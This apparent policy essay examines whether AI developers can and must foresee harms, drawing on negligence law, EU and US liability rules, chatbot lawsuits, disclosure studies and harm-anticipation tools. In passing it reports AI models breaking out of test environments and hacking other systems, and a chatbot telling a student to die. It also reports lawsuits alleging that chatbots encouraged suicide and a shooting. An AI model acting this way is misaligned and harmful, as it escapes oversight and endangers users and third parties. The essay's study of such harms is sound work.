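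The Code treats negligence as criminal only when it departs grossly from what a reasonable person would notice. Civil courts, which award compensation, require only a failure to take ordinary care, even by someone who did their honest best. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a farmer had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and the cottages burned too. His lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgement, even though that judgement was poor. The court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence.

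Deliberate ignorance can count as worse than negligence. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge. It said that wilful blindness applies to people who believe a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A manager who cancels a safety review because of what it will probably show is in much the same moral position.

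### How much looking is enough

A plausible basis for Premise 2 is that I owe you some care if I expose you to danger for my own purposes and you have no choice about it. British law took a large step towards this idea in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). A woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle containing a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. The House of Lords decided that the manufacturer could still owe her a duty of care. Lord Atkin explained that people must take reasonable care of those they ought to realise their actions are likely to affect. A benefit claimant is in a similar position, because the agency buys the software but the results affect the claimant.

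The harder matter is how far the duty extends. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. A person owes the precaution when

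B < P × L.

Suppose the fraud-detection company could spend $40,000 on an inquiry before launch. Its staff would interview claimants and benefit advisers, and run the system on old cases in which an appeal had reversed the agency's decision. Without the inquiry, there is a 2% chance of a fault that would cost claimants $5 million in evictions, debts and lost income. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5,000,000, or $100,000. This is more than the inquiry would cost, so the company has a duty to carry it out. The expected loss would equal the cost of the inquiry if the chance of the fault were 0.8%.

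This optimistically assumes that the inquiry is sure to avert the loss. If it has only an even chance of finding the fault, and a repair would cost $200,000, its expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × $4,800,000, or $48,000. The company still owes the inquiry, but the benefit only slightly exceeds the burden. Burdens can also be larger than they look. If the product is a screening tool for tuberculosis, a three-month inquiry means three months of missed diagnoses, and B should include these as well as the researchers' wages.

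Hand's formula has a serious weakness when the precaution is an inquiry. A barge owner can estimate P from experience, because barges have broken loose before, but developers often cannot estimate P without making the inquiry they are deciding whether to make. A team that has never spoken to a claimant may sincerely put the chance of serious harm at one in a thousand, calculate an expected loss of only $5,000, and decide that the inquiry would be a waste of money. Because the team would have to pay for the inquiry, it also has a motive to guess low.

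Part of the answer is to make a cheap check before an expensive one. Suppose the managers cannot tell whether the chance of the fault is 0.1% or 5%, and think the two equally likely. The average is 2.55%, which gives an expected loss of $127,500, so they should still pay for the full inquiry. Its expected net benefit is $87,500 if it always works. But they could do better by first spending $2,000 on a day of phone calls to benefit advisers, if the advisers could tell them which figure is right. They would then carry out the inquiry only if the chance was 5%, for a net benefit of $210,000. Half of that, less the price of the calls, gives an expected net benefit of $103,000.

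No one can run this calculation without some range for P, and for a really new product even the range may be guesswork. But a short initial search takes so little effort, compared with the harm that a system with power over people's income could do, that nearly any developer of such a system has a duty to do one. Whether they must then search further depends on what they find. The duty is not endless, because a team that has searched competently and found nothing worrying may stop.

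The fact that nobody else in the field makes such inquiries is a poor defence. Hand rejected that argument in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), after tugboats without working radios had missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held these owners liable because some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

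A developer could also pass Hand's test and still treat someone unfairly. Multiplying P by L treats a small loss to many people as equal to the ruin of a few, and if L is measured in lost earnings, harm to poor people counts for less.

### Blame for what one did not know

Hand's formula identifies what a developer ought to have done, but it may still be unfair to blame someone who did not realise they ought to do it. Holly Smith examined this problem in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). One of her examples is a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. The doctor did not know of the danger, but would have if he had read a recent medical journal.

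Smith divides such cases into two acts. The "benighting act" is the earlier failure to find something out, here the failure to read the journal. The later act is unwitting, because by then the doctor thinks the treatment is safe. The same division fits an AI project in which a team skips its review of possible harms in March and releases the system in good faith in June.

It is easy to criticise the team for skipping the review in March. Whether it is also to blame for the injuries in June is harder to decide, and depends partly on luck. Suppose two doctors skip the same article, but only one of them ever treats a premature baby. If we blame the unlucky doctor more, we blame him for something outside his control, but if we blame them equally, the baby's injury makes no difference to his guilt. We don't have to resolve this to accept Premise 3, because the neglect lies in skipping the review,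 so the charge applies equally to teams whose untested systems happen to hurt nobody.

Michael Zimmerman's *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997) and Gideon Rosen's *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) raise a deeper objection. If someone does wrong out of ignorance, they are to blame for it only if they are to blame for being ignorant, which requires that they did something blameworthy earlier, such as failing to investigate. But they may not have realised that this earlier failure was wrong, and then the same question arises about that ignorance. The chain can end only where somebody knew that they were doing wrong and did it anyway.

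Rosen thinks such moments are rare or at least very hard to identify, so we should seldom be confident that anyone is to blame. His best-known example is a slaveholder in the ancient world who has never met anyone who doubted that slavery was acceptable. An engineer might similarly plead that her teachers graded her on test accuracy, conferences accepted her papers for it, and it never occurred to her that she should ask who might get hurt.

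William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that the chain can end in a vice. People can remain ignorant because they are arrogant, lazy or dismissive of others, and we can blame them if they had the ability and opportunity to do better. His example is Mr Potter, the grasping banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sincerely sees nothing wrong with his methods. George Sher, in *Who Knew?* (2009), went further, denying that responsibility always depends on awareness. He describes a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car because she becomes absorbed in a problem at her children's school. She never knowingly does wrong, but most people hold her responsible, and Sher thinks they are right because her lapse comes from her own character and way of thinking.

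FitzPatrick's reply fits AI developers better than Rosen's example of the slaveholder does. Nobody around the slaveholder questioned slavery, whereas an engineer in 2026 works in a field whose conferences have discussed harmful consequences for years. I would still excuse a junior programmer more readily than a head of product, because the programmer had less chance to learn and could have changed less. People may also knowingly do wrong more often than Rosen supposes. A familiar example is the person working to a deadline who says the team should check something before launch, then launches without checking it.

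Even if Rosen and Zimmerman are right, a weaker form of premise 3 still holds. They deny that the ignorant are blameworthy, without denying that they do wrong. A team could have breached its duty and owe its victims an apology and compensation, even though nobody on the team deserves to feel guilty. "Neglect" in this sense describes how the team treated people and leaves open how harshly to judge its members.

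### Judging after the event

Anyone who investigates a harm already knows that it happened, and this distorts their view of how likely it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, now called hindsight bias, in 1975. People who had learned the outcome of a little-known historical event rated that outcome as more probable than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

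The bias affects judgements of negligence directly. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Some had to decide beforehand whether the city should pay, and three-quarters of them thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. Others learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and more than half of them judged the city negligent. Instructions that warned people about the bias did not significantly reduce it.

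Premises 1 and 3 depend on judgements of this kind, so their defenders should guard against the bias. Evidence dated before the harm helps, as it did with Grok, where critics described the harm months in advance. Investigators can also give the project's original plans to experts who do not know what happened and ask what they would worry about. If none mentions the harm, the developers have a good case that failing to foresee it was not neglect.

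Written evidence, however, gives teams a reason not to look for harm or record it. If the fraud-detection team looks into irregular earnings, writes a memo about the danger and does nothing, the memo can later prove recklessness. If the team never looks, a court may find only negligence, or no fault at all. A company lawyer could reasonably advise the team to write less down. A duty to look for harm works badly unless failing to look has its own consequences, for example because a regulator demands the record.

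### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be impossible to say which of them is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. An AI product may combine one company's model with a second company's data and a third company's software, and a public agency may then give it to an overworked caseworker to use. If it causes harm, each contributor can say, often sincerely, that the harm came from someone else's part.

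Sharing a duty does not remove it from anyone, and Hand's formula helps to divide it. The vendor in the example would pay $40,000 for an inquiry, but the agency already has years of complaints and appeals in its files and might learn the same thing for $5,000. The agency should do that part of the work, but the vendor has to ask whether it has, since a phone call costs almost nothing. At X, nobody had settled how to divide the duty, and safety staff struggled to find out which xAI team to approach about Grok.

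American policymakers have considered similar ideas. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, asks in *Liability Rules and Standards* whether some companies should bear more responsibility because they are better able to identify and reduce risks. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a product liability bill for states that would authorise joint and several liability along the chain of companies behind a harmful model. Under that rule, an injured person can recover the full amount from any one of the companies at fault and leave them to settle their shares. The victim does not have to work out how much each company was to blame, but a small firm could have to pay for a large one's mistake.

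### Foreseeability in European law

The EU's AI Act turns much of premises 2 and 3 into law for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take measures against them. They must repeat this work throughout the system's life, using what they learn after release, and must consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

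Providers must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A provider therefore cannot consider only customers who follow the manual. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which leaves out some of the wider social effects that concern Parvin and Pollock.

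These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

European victims who want compensation need other laws. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the resulting gaps and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly fills these gaps. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.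 A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer's own failure to discover it is no defence. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it does not compensate a claimant whose only loss is a month's benefits.

### American lawsuits over chatbots

American courts are dealing with foreseeability case by case, and most of the prominent cases concern chatbots. An early one was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot character. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims, including negligence, to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company should have foreseen the danger.

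*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 more complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October alone. Eight came from state attorneys general, who filed separately but used the same outside lawyers. They mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. They also cite whistleblowers whose statements suggest that the company should have known of the dangers. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states may consider many of the same claims.

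Four of the other complaints came from private individuals in San Francisco, whose lawyers include the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law. The group's statement (Tech Justice Law, 2026) describes three of them, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the claims in those three range from negligence to "deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide". The plaintiffs thus allege both carelessness and intent, as lawyers often do when they cannot yet see a company's internal records. California has already combined many earlier suits into one coordinated proceeding. These are allegations, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

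OpenAI's defence in another case disputes premises 1 and 2. A woman has sued over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

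Florida law treats these claims separately. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the state's supreme court held that a duty of care arises when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" to others. The risk can be quite general at this stage. Whether the particular injury was foreseeable matters later, when a court decides whether the defendant's carelessness was a legal cause of it. Even if OpenAI is right that it could not have predicted this attack by this man, it could certainly have foreseen that some users would discuss violence with a chatbot, and a duty might follow from that. Whether the company broke such a duty would depend on what the gunman typed and what a reasonable safety system would have done about it.

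### Liability for what nobody intended

Several American proposals would make these suits easier to win. Under the AI LEAD Act, a bill before the U.S. Senate, a person who alleges a defective design would still generally have to prove that the developer could have reduced the "foreseeable risks of harm" by adopting a reasonable alternative. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that the CLAIM Act, a proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

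The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to abolishing the excuse. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its sponsors had recent incidents in mind. Jacobs complained in November that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The attorneys general raise the same concern in the October suits, citing OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

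A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would go as far as imposing strict liability for catastrophic harm, which means that the developer pays whether or not it was careless. In any case under the bill, the developer could not plead that its model "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design". Under strict liability, courts would not need to estimate P, but the developer would have a financial reason to estimate it because it would bear the loss.

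Strict liability, though, does not require a finding of neglect. A developer that had searched thoroughly for harms and been unlucky would pay as much as one that had never looked. That may be a fair way to share the costs of a dangerous and profitable activity, but the payment would no longer show whether the developer had done wrong. Strict liability could also discourage useful work by careful teams that cannot afford insurance.

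The SAFE AI Act would not cover most such teams, because it concerns frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems. The vendor of a fraud detector or a university group with a conservation tool would still answer mainly to ordinary negligence law. Even the largest companies would not be affected soon. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

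## How far AI teams can foresee harm, and which methods help

Under ordinary negligence law, a developer is liable for harm that a reasonable search would have revealed. This is fair only if such a search has some chance of success. Studies of researchers and companies suggest that many have barely looked for possible harms, so their record is a poor guide to how much harm they could predict if they tried.

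### What researchers say and what they do

Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities for *That's important, but*. Nine worked mainly in AI or closely related areas, and nine had released a system to the public. All 20 thought researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had already seen some result from their own work. Yet none looked for them as a regular part of a project. Ten admitted they spent too little time on this, and four said they spent none.

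The researchers usually found out about harms afterwards. One had put a prototype online and was astonished when the public sent it more than a million inputs that could make it fail. Another switched to a different research topic after reading Reddit comments about a video of her project. Thirteen of the 18 said that such an experience had changed their later decisions, and three of these had abandoned a project or an idea. They were willing to act on harms they knew about, but nothing in their working routine prompted them to look for harms.

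Many researchers blamed the pressure to publish quickly or said they had no method. Others thought the question did not concern them. One professor, who hoped her research would reduce a social problem, saw no sense in worrying about negative effects. Several relied on their university's institutional review board, the committee that protects people who take part in experiments, but American federal rules bar these boards from considering a project's wider effects on society.

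Twenty interviews cannot establish how common these habits are, and the field has changed since 2023. But Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) found something similar in a small study at Google, reported in *Farsight*. They asked ten employees who wrote prompts for language models whether they usually considered possible harms while doing so. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI did, and none of the other six did. Training may explain the difference, or people who already worry about harm may be more likely to seek training.

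### Impact statements and model cards

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS required every author to write an impact statement covering possible misuse and the consequences of failure. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examines the statements in 35 of that year's papers. Some authors treated any technical advance as a benefit to society. Some assumed that harm could come only from malicious users or careless engineers downstream, and others thought of harm only as war or mass disaster. One team wrote that a failure of its method would confuse researchers and engineers but have no ethical or social consequences. Better statements named people who might suffer, such as the crowd workers who label data, or admitted that the effects were hard to foresee.

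Boyarskaya and colleagues did not report how often each pattern occurred, and they used whichever papers were already online, so their study does not show how common these bad habits are. They attribute the lapses to "failures of imagination", a phrase from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Timing probably mattered too, because authors wrote the statements after finishing the research. A scientist whom Do and colleagues interviewed complained that such statements make people think about consequences while writing a paper, when they should have done so while designing the study.

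Conferences have since made the exercise routine. NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. Under its 2025 rules, the organisers rejected any paper without the checklist, which includes a question about positive and negative effects on society. Authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason. The International Conference on Machine Learning still required an impact statement in 2025, but it offered a ready-made one that authors could paste in without considering the consequences of their work. It says that the work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

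Developers who publish models often write even less. A model card is a short document that describes a model and its limits. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected about 461,000 of them from the platform Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and in four out of five of those, the developers had left the template's request for information in place. After the researchers removed exact copies, 2,672 cards remained with a risk section of their own.

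These developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias. Both they and academic researchers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harms are hard to anticipate because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. This explanation is only partly convincing, because anyone who releases a voice-cloning model can expect scammers to use it.

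### What companies told their investors

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026), the largest study of what companies anticipated, compared the risks that companies disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission with what later went wrong. Companies registered with the Commission must disclose their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability if they mislead. The study covered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into 24 types of risk, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100.

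For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. The researchers checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk by the time the incident began, and whether it mentioned the risk in its next report or reported the incident itself.

| | Disclosed before | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed after** | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
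| **Not disclosed after** | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Two incidents from November 2024, both involving Google's parent company Alphabet, illustrate the method. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had disclosed that type of risk in its filings before the incident and did so again afterwards. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident.

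Companies disclosed the risk of some types of harm far more often than others. They disclosed the relevant risk in 67% of "system failures", in which a system breaks down, makes errors or falls to an attack. They did so in 2% of "social system harms", which are damage to the supply of reliable information, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. Both figures include risks that companies disclosed only afterwards. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand, which is closer to foresight, in 62% of system failures and 1% of social system harms.

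A company that lists many risks will match many incidents by luck. To account for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed the risk beforehand for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. They did only somewhat better than chance on system failures, and their lack of disclosure about social system harms is more striking.

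Disclosure has improved for most types of harm. Companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk in 68% of the incidents from 2022, but in only 26% of those from the first half of 2026. For stereotyping and other harms to the standing of social groups, the share without disclosure fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then. For social system harms, it fell only from 99% to 96%.

### Why disclosure is a poor measure of foresight

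A company may foresee a harm but not tell investors about it because it won't cost them money. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is the more likely explanation for the missing social harms. A person may be able to sue a company for violating their privacy, but rarely for a decline in the quality of public information. A company's size also matters. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because no single incident was large enough to worry its shareholders.

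Disclosure can also overstate foresight, since a lawyer can write a general warning about AI without anyone having studied a product. In almost half of the valid matches, the disclosure was a general sentence about all of a company's AI. When an incident occurred after a company had disclosed the risk, the company left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and in most of the rest made only vague revisions. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all matched incidents. The study also leaves out companies that do not file with the Commission, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents in the databases than any company in the study except Alphabet.

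Even so, the study supports premise 1 better than a single scandal can. In almost 45% of the incidents, a company had named the type of harm in a legal document beforehand, so it could not later claim that such harm was unimaginable. But the types are so broad that a company could have disclosed one without being able to foresee the particular incident in any useful way. A designer cannot tell from "false or misleading information", for example, who will suffer or how.

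The harms in the other half were foreseeable. The 24 types come from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that researchers first released in 2024 and compiled from published lists of risks. At least for incidents since then, someone outside the company had already described the type of harm in print. A company that failed to anticipate it had usually either not read about it or read about it and decided that investors did not need to know.

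### Imagining that the project has failed

To get better at foreseeing harm, teams can start with the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. It needs only a plan and the people who will carry it out. The leader asks them to imagine a future in which the project has failed completely. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. They read out their reasons in turn, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan. Someone who would feel disloyal criticising a colleague's plan may find it easier to explain a failure that everyone has agreed to imagine.

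Experiments offer some support for this. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people give more reasons for an event when they treat it as certain than when they treat it as possible. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins gave people a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university, and found that a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it. Neither experiment tested whether people correctly identified what would cause a failure. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommends premortems for AI projects and compares them with the wargames of American defence and intelligence agencies, but offers no measurements.

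An ordinary premortem also misses harm done by a project that meets its goals, because the team imagines only a failure to meet them. A fraud detector that caught plenty of fraud but cut off honest claimants would look like a success. To find that harm, the leader would have to tell the team to imagine that the system met every target but hurt people, and to explain who was hurt and how.

### Scenarios, cards and forms

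Designers also prompt this kind of thinking with design fiction, in which they invent a future where people use the technology, then describe its social and political results. Other teams use cards with questions, such as what difficulties a system would meet in another country. Pang and Reinecke (2023), in *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, warn that design fiction can exaggerate and is hard to evaluate, and that people have often just assumed that such methods work. None of the 20 scientists in the interview study had used any of these methods.

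Impact assessment forms are more structured, and some governments already require them. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) notes that hardly anyone had tested whether these forms work. In its classroom study, teams filled in one of three well-known forms for an imaginary video chatbot, which in one version held first interviews with job candidates. The forms showed some potential to help people imagine harms and ways to reduce them. But a class has time for the exercise and no product to launch, so the result may not apply to a company with a deadline.

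### Asking a language model

A language model can produce examples of harm in seconds. AHA!, which Zana Buçinca and colleagues built in 2023, starts from a description of where and how someone plans to use an AI system. The tool writes a short story for each combination of a group of people involved and a common fault, such as a wrong prediction, but stops before the consequences. Crowd workers and a language model then describe what harm might follow. The researchers collected 4,113 harms for five planned systems, and found that people and the model together produced a more varied set than either did alone. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI said that the tool helped them find harms they would have missed, but some feared that it would turn moral reflection into a formality.

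Wang and colleagues built on this idea with Farsight, which runs inside the software where people write prompts. Farsight takes only the prompt as input, compares it with news reports of past incidents and displays the most similar ones. A language model then suggests how people might use the application, whom it would affect and how it might harm them. The user can edit these suggestions in a branching diagram and add others.

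The researchers tested Farsight on 42 people at Google. Each first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then studied a different application using Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a document that combined existing guidance, with 14 people in each group. Afterwards, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms than at the start, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more. The group with the document listed 0.14 fewer. So people seem to have learned something from the tool that they could still use without it, at least a few minutes later.

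Seven raters with experience in responsible AI scored the harms, and on average they rated the later ones no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. But the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Four of the seven had also co-written the paper, and none took part as a member of a group likely to suffer the harms. A longer list is useful if one of the extra harms matters, but these ratings are not enough to tell whether one did.

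### Learning from past incidents

People who don't know about past AI failures are less able to foresee similar ones. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) attributes repeated failures to this ignorance. For example, Microsoft released a chatbot in 2016 that learned hate speech from users, and in 2020 a chatbot from the South Korean company Scatter Lab used offensive language with LGBTQ people and people with disabilities. Pang and Reinecke suggest prompting developers with past examples, because research on creativity shows that good examples help people generate ideas.

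Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, describe a system that chooses the examples. A user enters a description of a product. A language model assigns it a value for each of eight features, including its technology, its field of use and the people it serves. The system then scores each of the incidents in its database, which has grown to 2,034, with the formula

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b).

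Each m is 1 if the product and the incident match on a given feature and 0 otherwise, and s measures how similar their written descriptions are. The weights β and the constant b are learned in training, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A shared technology has the largest weight (1.178), and a shared way of interacting with users has the smallest (0.489). The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, along with scenarios and possible precautions that a language model has written for the new product.

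For an email marketing tool, RiskLens retrieved a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler search based only on similar wording retrieved one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge. A language model acting as judge chose the RiskLens result in 86.2% of 246 such comparisons. The same model had provided the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so its choices may partly reflect that overlap. One of the RiskLens researchers independently compared 50 of the pairs and agreed with the judge on 86%.

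Twenty-one people, mostly graduate students and researchers, then used RiskLens to revise their own plans for assessing a product. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the questionnaire, including completeness and rigour. One said that a judgement that began as "just like a gut feeling" became easier to defend with evidence. But Tang and colleagues had no comparison group or independent ratings, and people are likely to think a plan has improved after spending another hour on it, with or without RiskLens.

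Retrieval also can't find harms that are missing from its database. Incident records depend on press coverage, which is skewed towards large companies and English-speaking countries. A search won't show what happens to rural claimants when a benefits system fails, for example, if no journalist has reported it.

### From faults to harms

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, work forwards from known weaknesses in AI systems. They concentrate on five, which they call biases:

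- unrepresentative data
- poor stand-ins for what the system should measure
- unsuitable model design
- testing on the wrong data
- use in a setting for which nobody designed the system

ECHO is a participatory method of the kind others have called for, but it uses a survey, which doesn't allow the discussion that a panel would. A language model first listed stakeholders in two uses of AI, hiring and medical diagnosis, and the researchers reduced each list to four. They produced 40 short scenarios, one for every combination of bias, stakeholder and use. After a one-hour lecture, 251 students each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms for each from a list. ChatGPT answered the same questions for all 40 scenarios.

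The output is a grid that links each bias to the harms people expect from it. Of the students who considered how a system tested on the wrong data might harm job applicants, 72% chose lost opportunities. A developer could use the grid to decide which part of a design to check first. But each scenario received only about 16 answers, and there was strong evidence that different biases led people to expect different harms in only one of the eight combinations of stakeholder and use. The students were also guessing about the lives of patients and managers, and a few chose violence for scenarios that contained none.

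Tantalaki and colleagues left social system harms off ECHO's list because these harms are too diffuse to trace to a particular design decision. Companies also almost never mention them to investors, so a team that used ECHO and read its rivals' filings would probably not find them in either.

### More ideas, or less harm?

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) observes that tools using language models offer realistic examples to broaden the range of consequences people consider. The evidence that they broaden it is reasonable for Farsight and weaker for the other tools. None of the studies of these tools followed a product after its release to see whether it hurt fewer people, and Wang and colleagues state that Farsight does not yet help people reduce the harms they find.

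It would be hard to prove that these methods prevent harm. Suppose one AI project in 50 causes serious harm, and a method would halve that rate. A trial would need about 2,300 projects with the method and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nobody is likely to run such a trial soon, so the lack of proof is not evidence that the methods are useless.

Researchers could run a cheaper test by giving teams the original plans of projects whose harms are now on record, without revealing what happened, and counting how often each method helps them identify the harm that occurred. This would also keep hindsight bias out of the scoring, provided that the judges decided in advance which answers counted as correct. The incidents would have to be recent, because a language model may have been trained on reports of older ones.

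Results from surgery suggest some caution about checklists. A 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world reported that deaths after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when staff adopted a safety checklist. But a 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant fall in deaths after such checklists became mandatory. Staff who complete a checklist only because they must may get little from it, and the same is probably true of an engineer who pastes in a ready-made impact statement.

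There is better evidence that outside pressure reduces harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also mention that AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. The self-driving car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after a crash in October 2023, and Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Teams also need a reason to act on the harms they foresee. At X, staff had reportedly warned managers about sexualised images for months, so a better brainstorming method would have added nothing.

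### When the need for change comes too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that foresight fails when it would be most useful. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. If he is right, developers cannot fulfil a duty to anticipate harm.

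The dilemma applies fully only to new things, and much AI is not new. When Scatter Lab released its chatbot, the Microsoft case was already four years old and famous. A company that plans to automate welfare checks can read what happened to others that did so. Such teams can already see the need for change, and change is still easy because they have not built anything yet.

When a system is new, Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct. An agency trying an unfamiliar fraud detector could start in one district, keep enough caseworkers who know the old procedure, and insist on a contract that lets it switch the system off. The agency wouldn't need to predict what will go wrong, but it would need to watch for problems by asking claimants as well as reading the system's reports.

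Some steps in an AI project are hard to reverse, even though an engineer can change software overnight. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers cannot quickly return to processing cases by hand, and a company that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. Before taking such a step, developers should investigate possible harms much more thoroughly, or wait until they have learned more from a limited release.

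### Too many imaginary harms

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a different complaint in *If and Then* (2007), an essay on the ethics of nanotechnology. He said that writers on the subject often begin with a remote possibility, then drop the "if" and treat it as a pressing problem. For example, they might say that if brain implants could someday read thoughts, then society needs rules about mental privacy now. Nordmann considered this wasteful because people have limited moral attention, and giving it to imaginary problems leaves less for present ones.

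Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that an unlikely event can still deserve attention if enough is at stake. This seems right in principle, and Hand's formula, which multiplies the probability of a loss by its size, implies the same. But applying it requires rough estimates of both, and Farsight's raters could hardly agree on either. A team therefore cannot simply rank a machine-generated list of harms by severity and likelihood and rely on the result.

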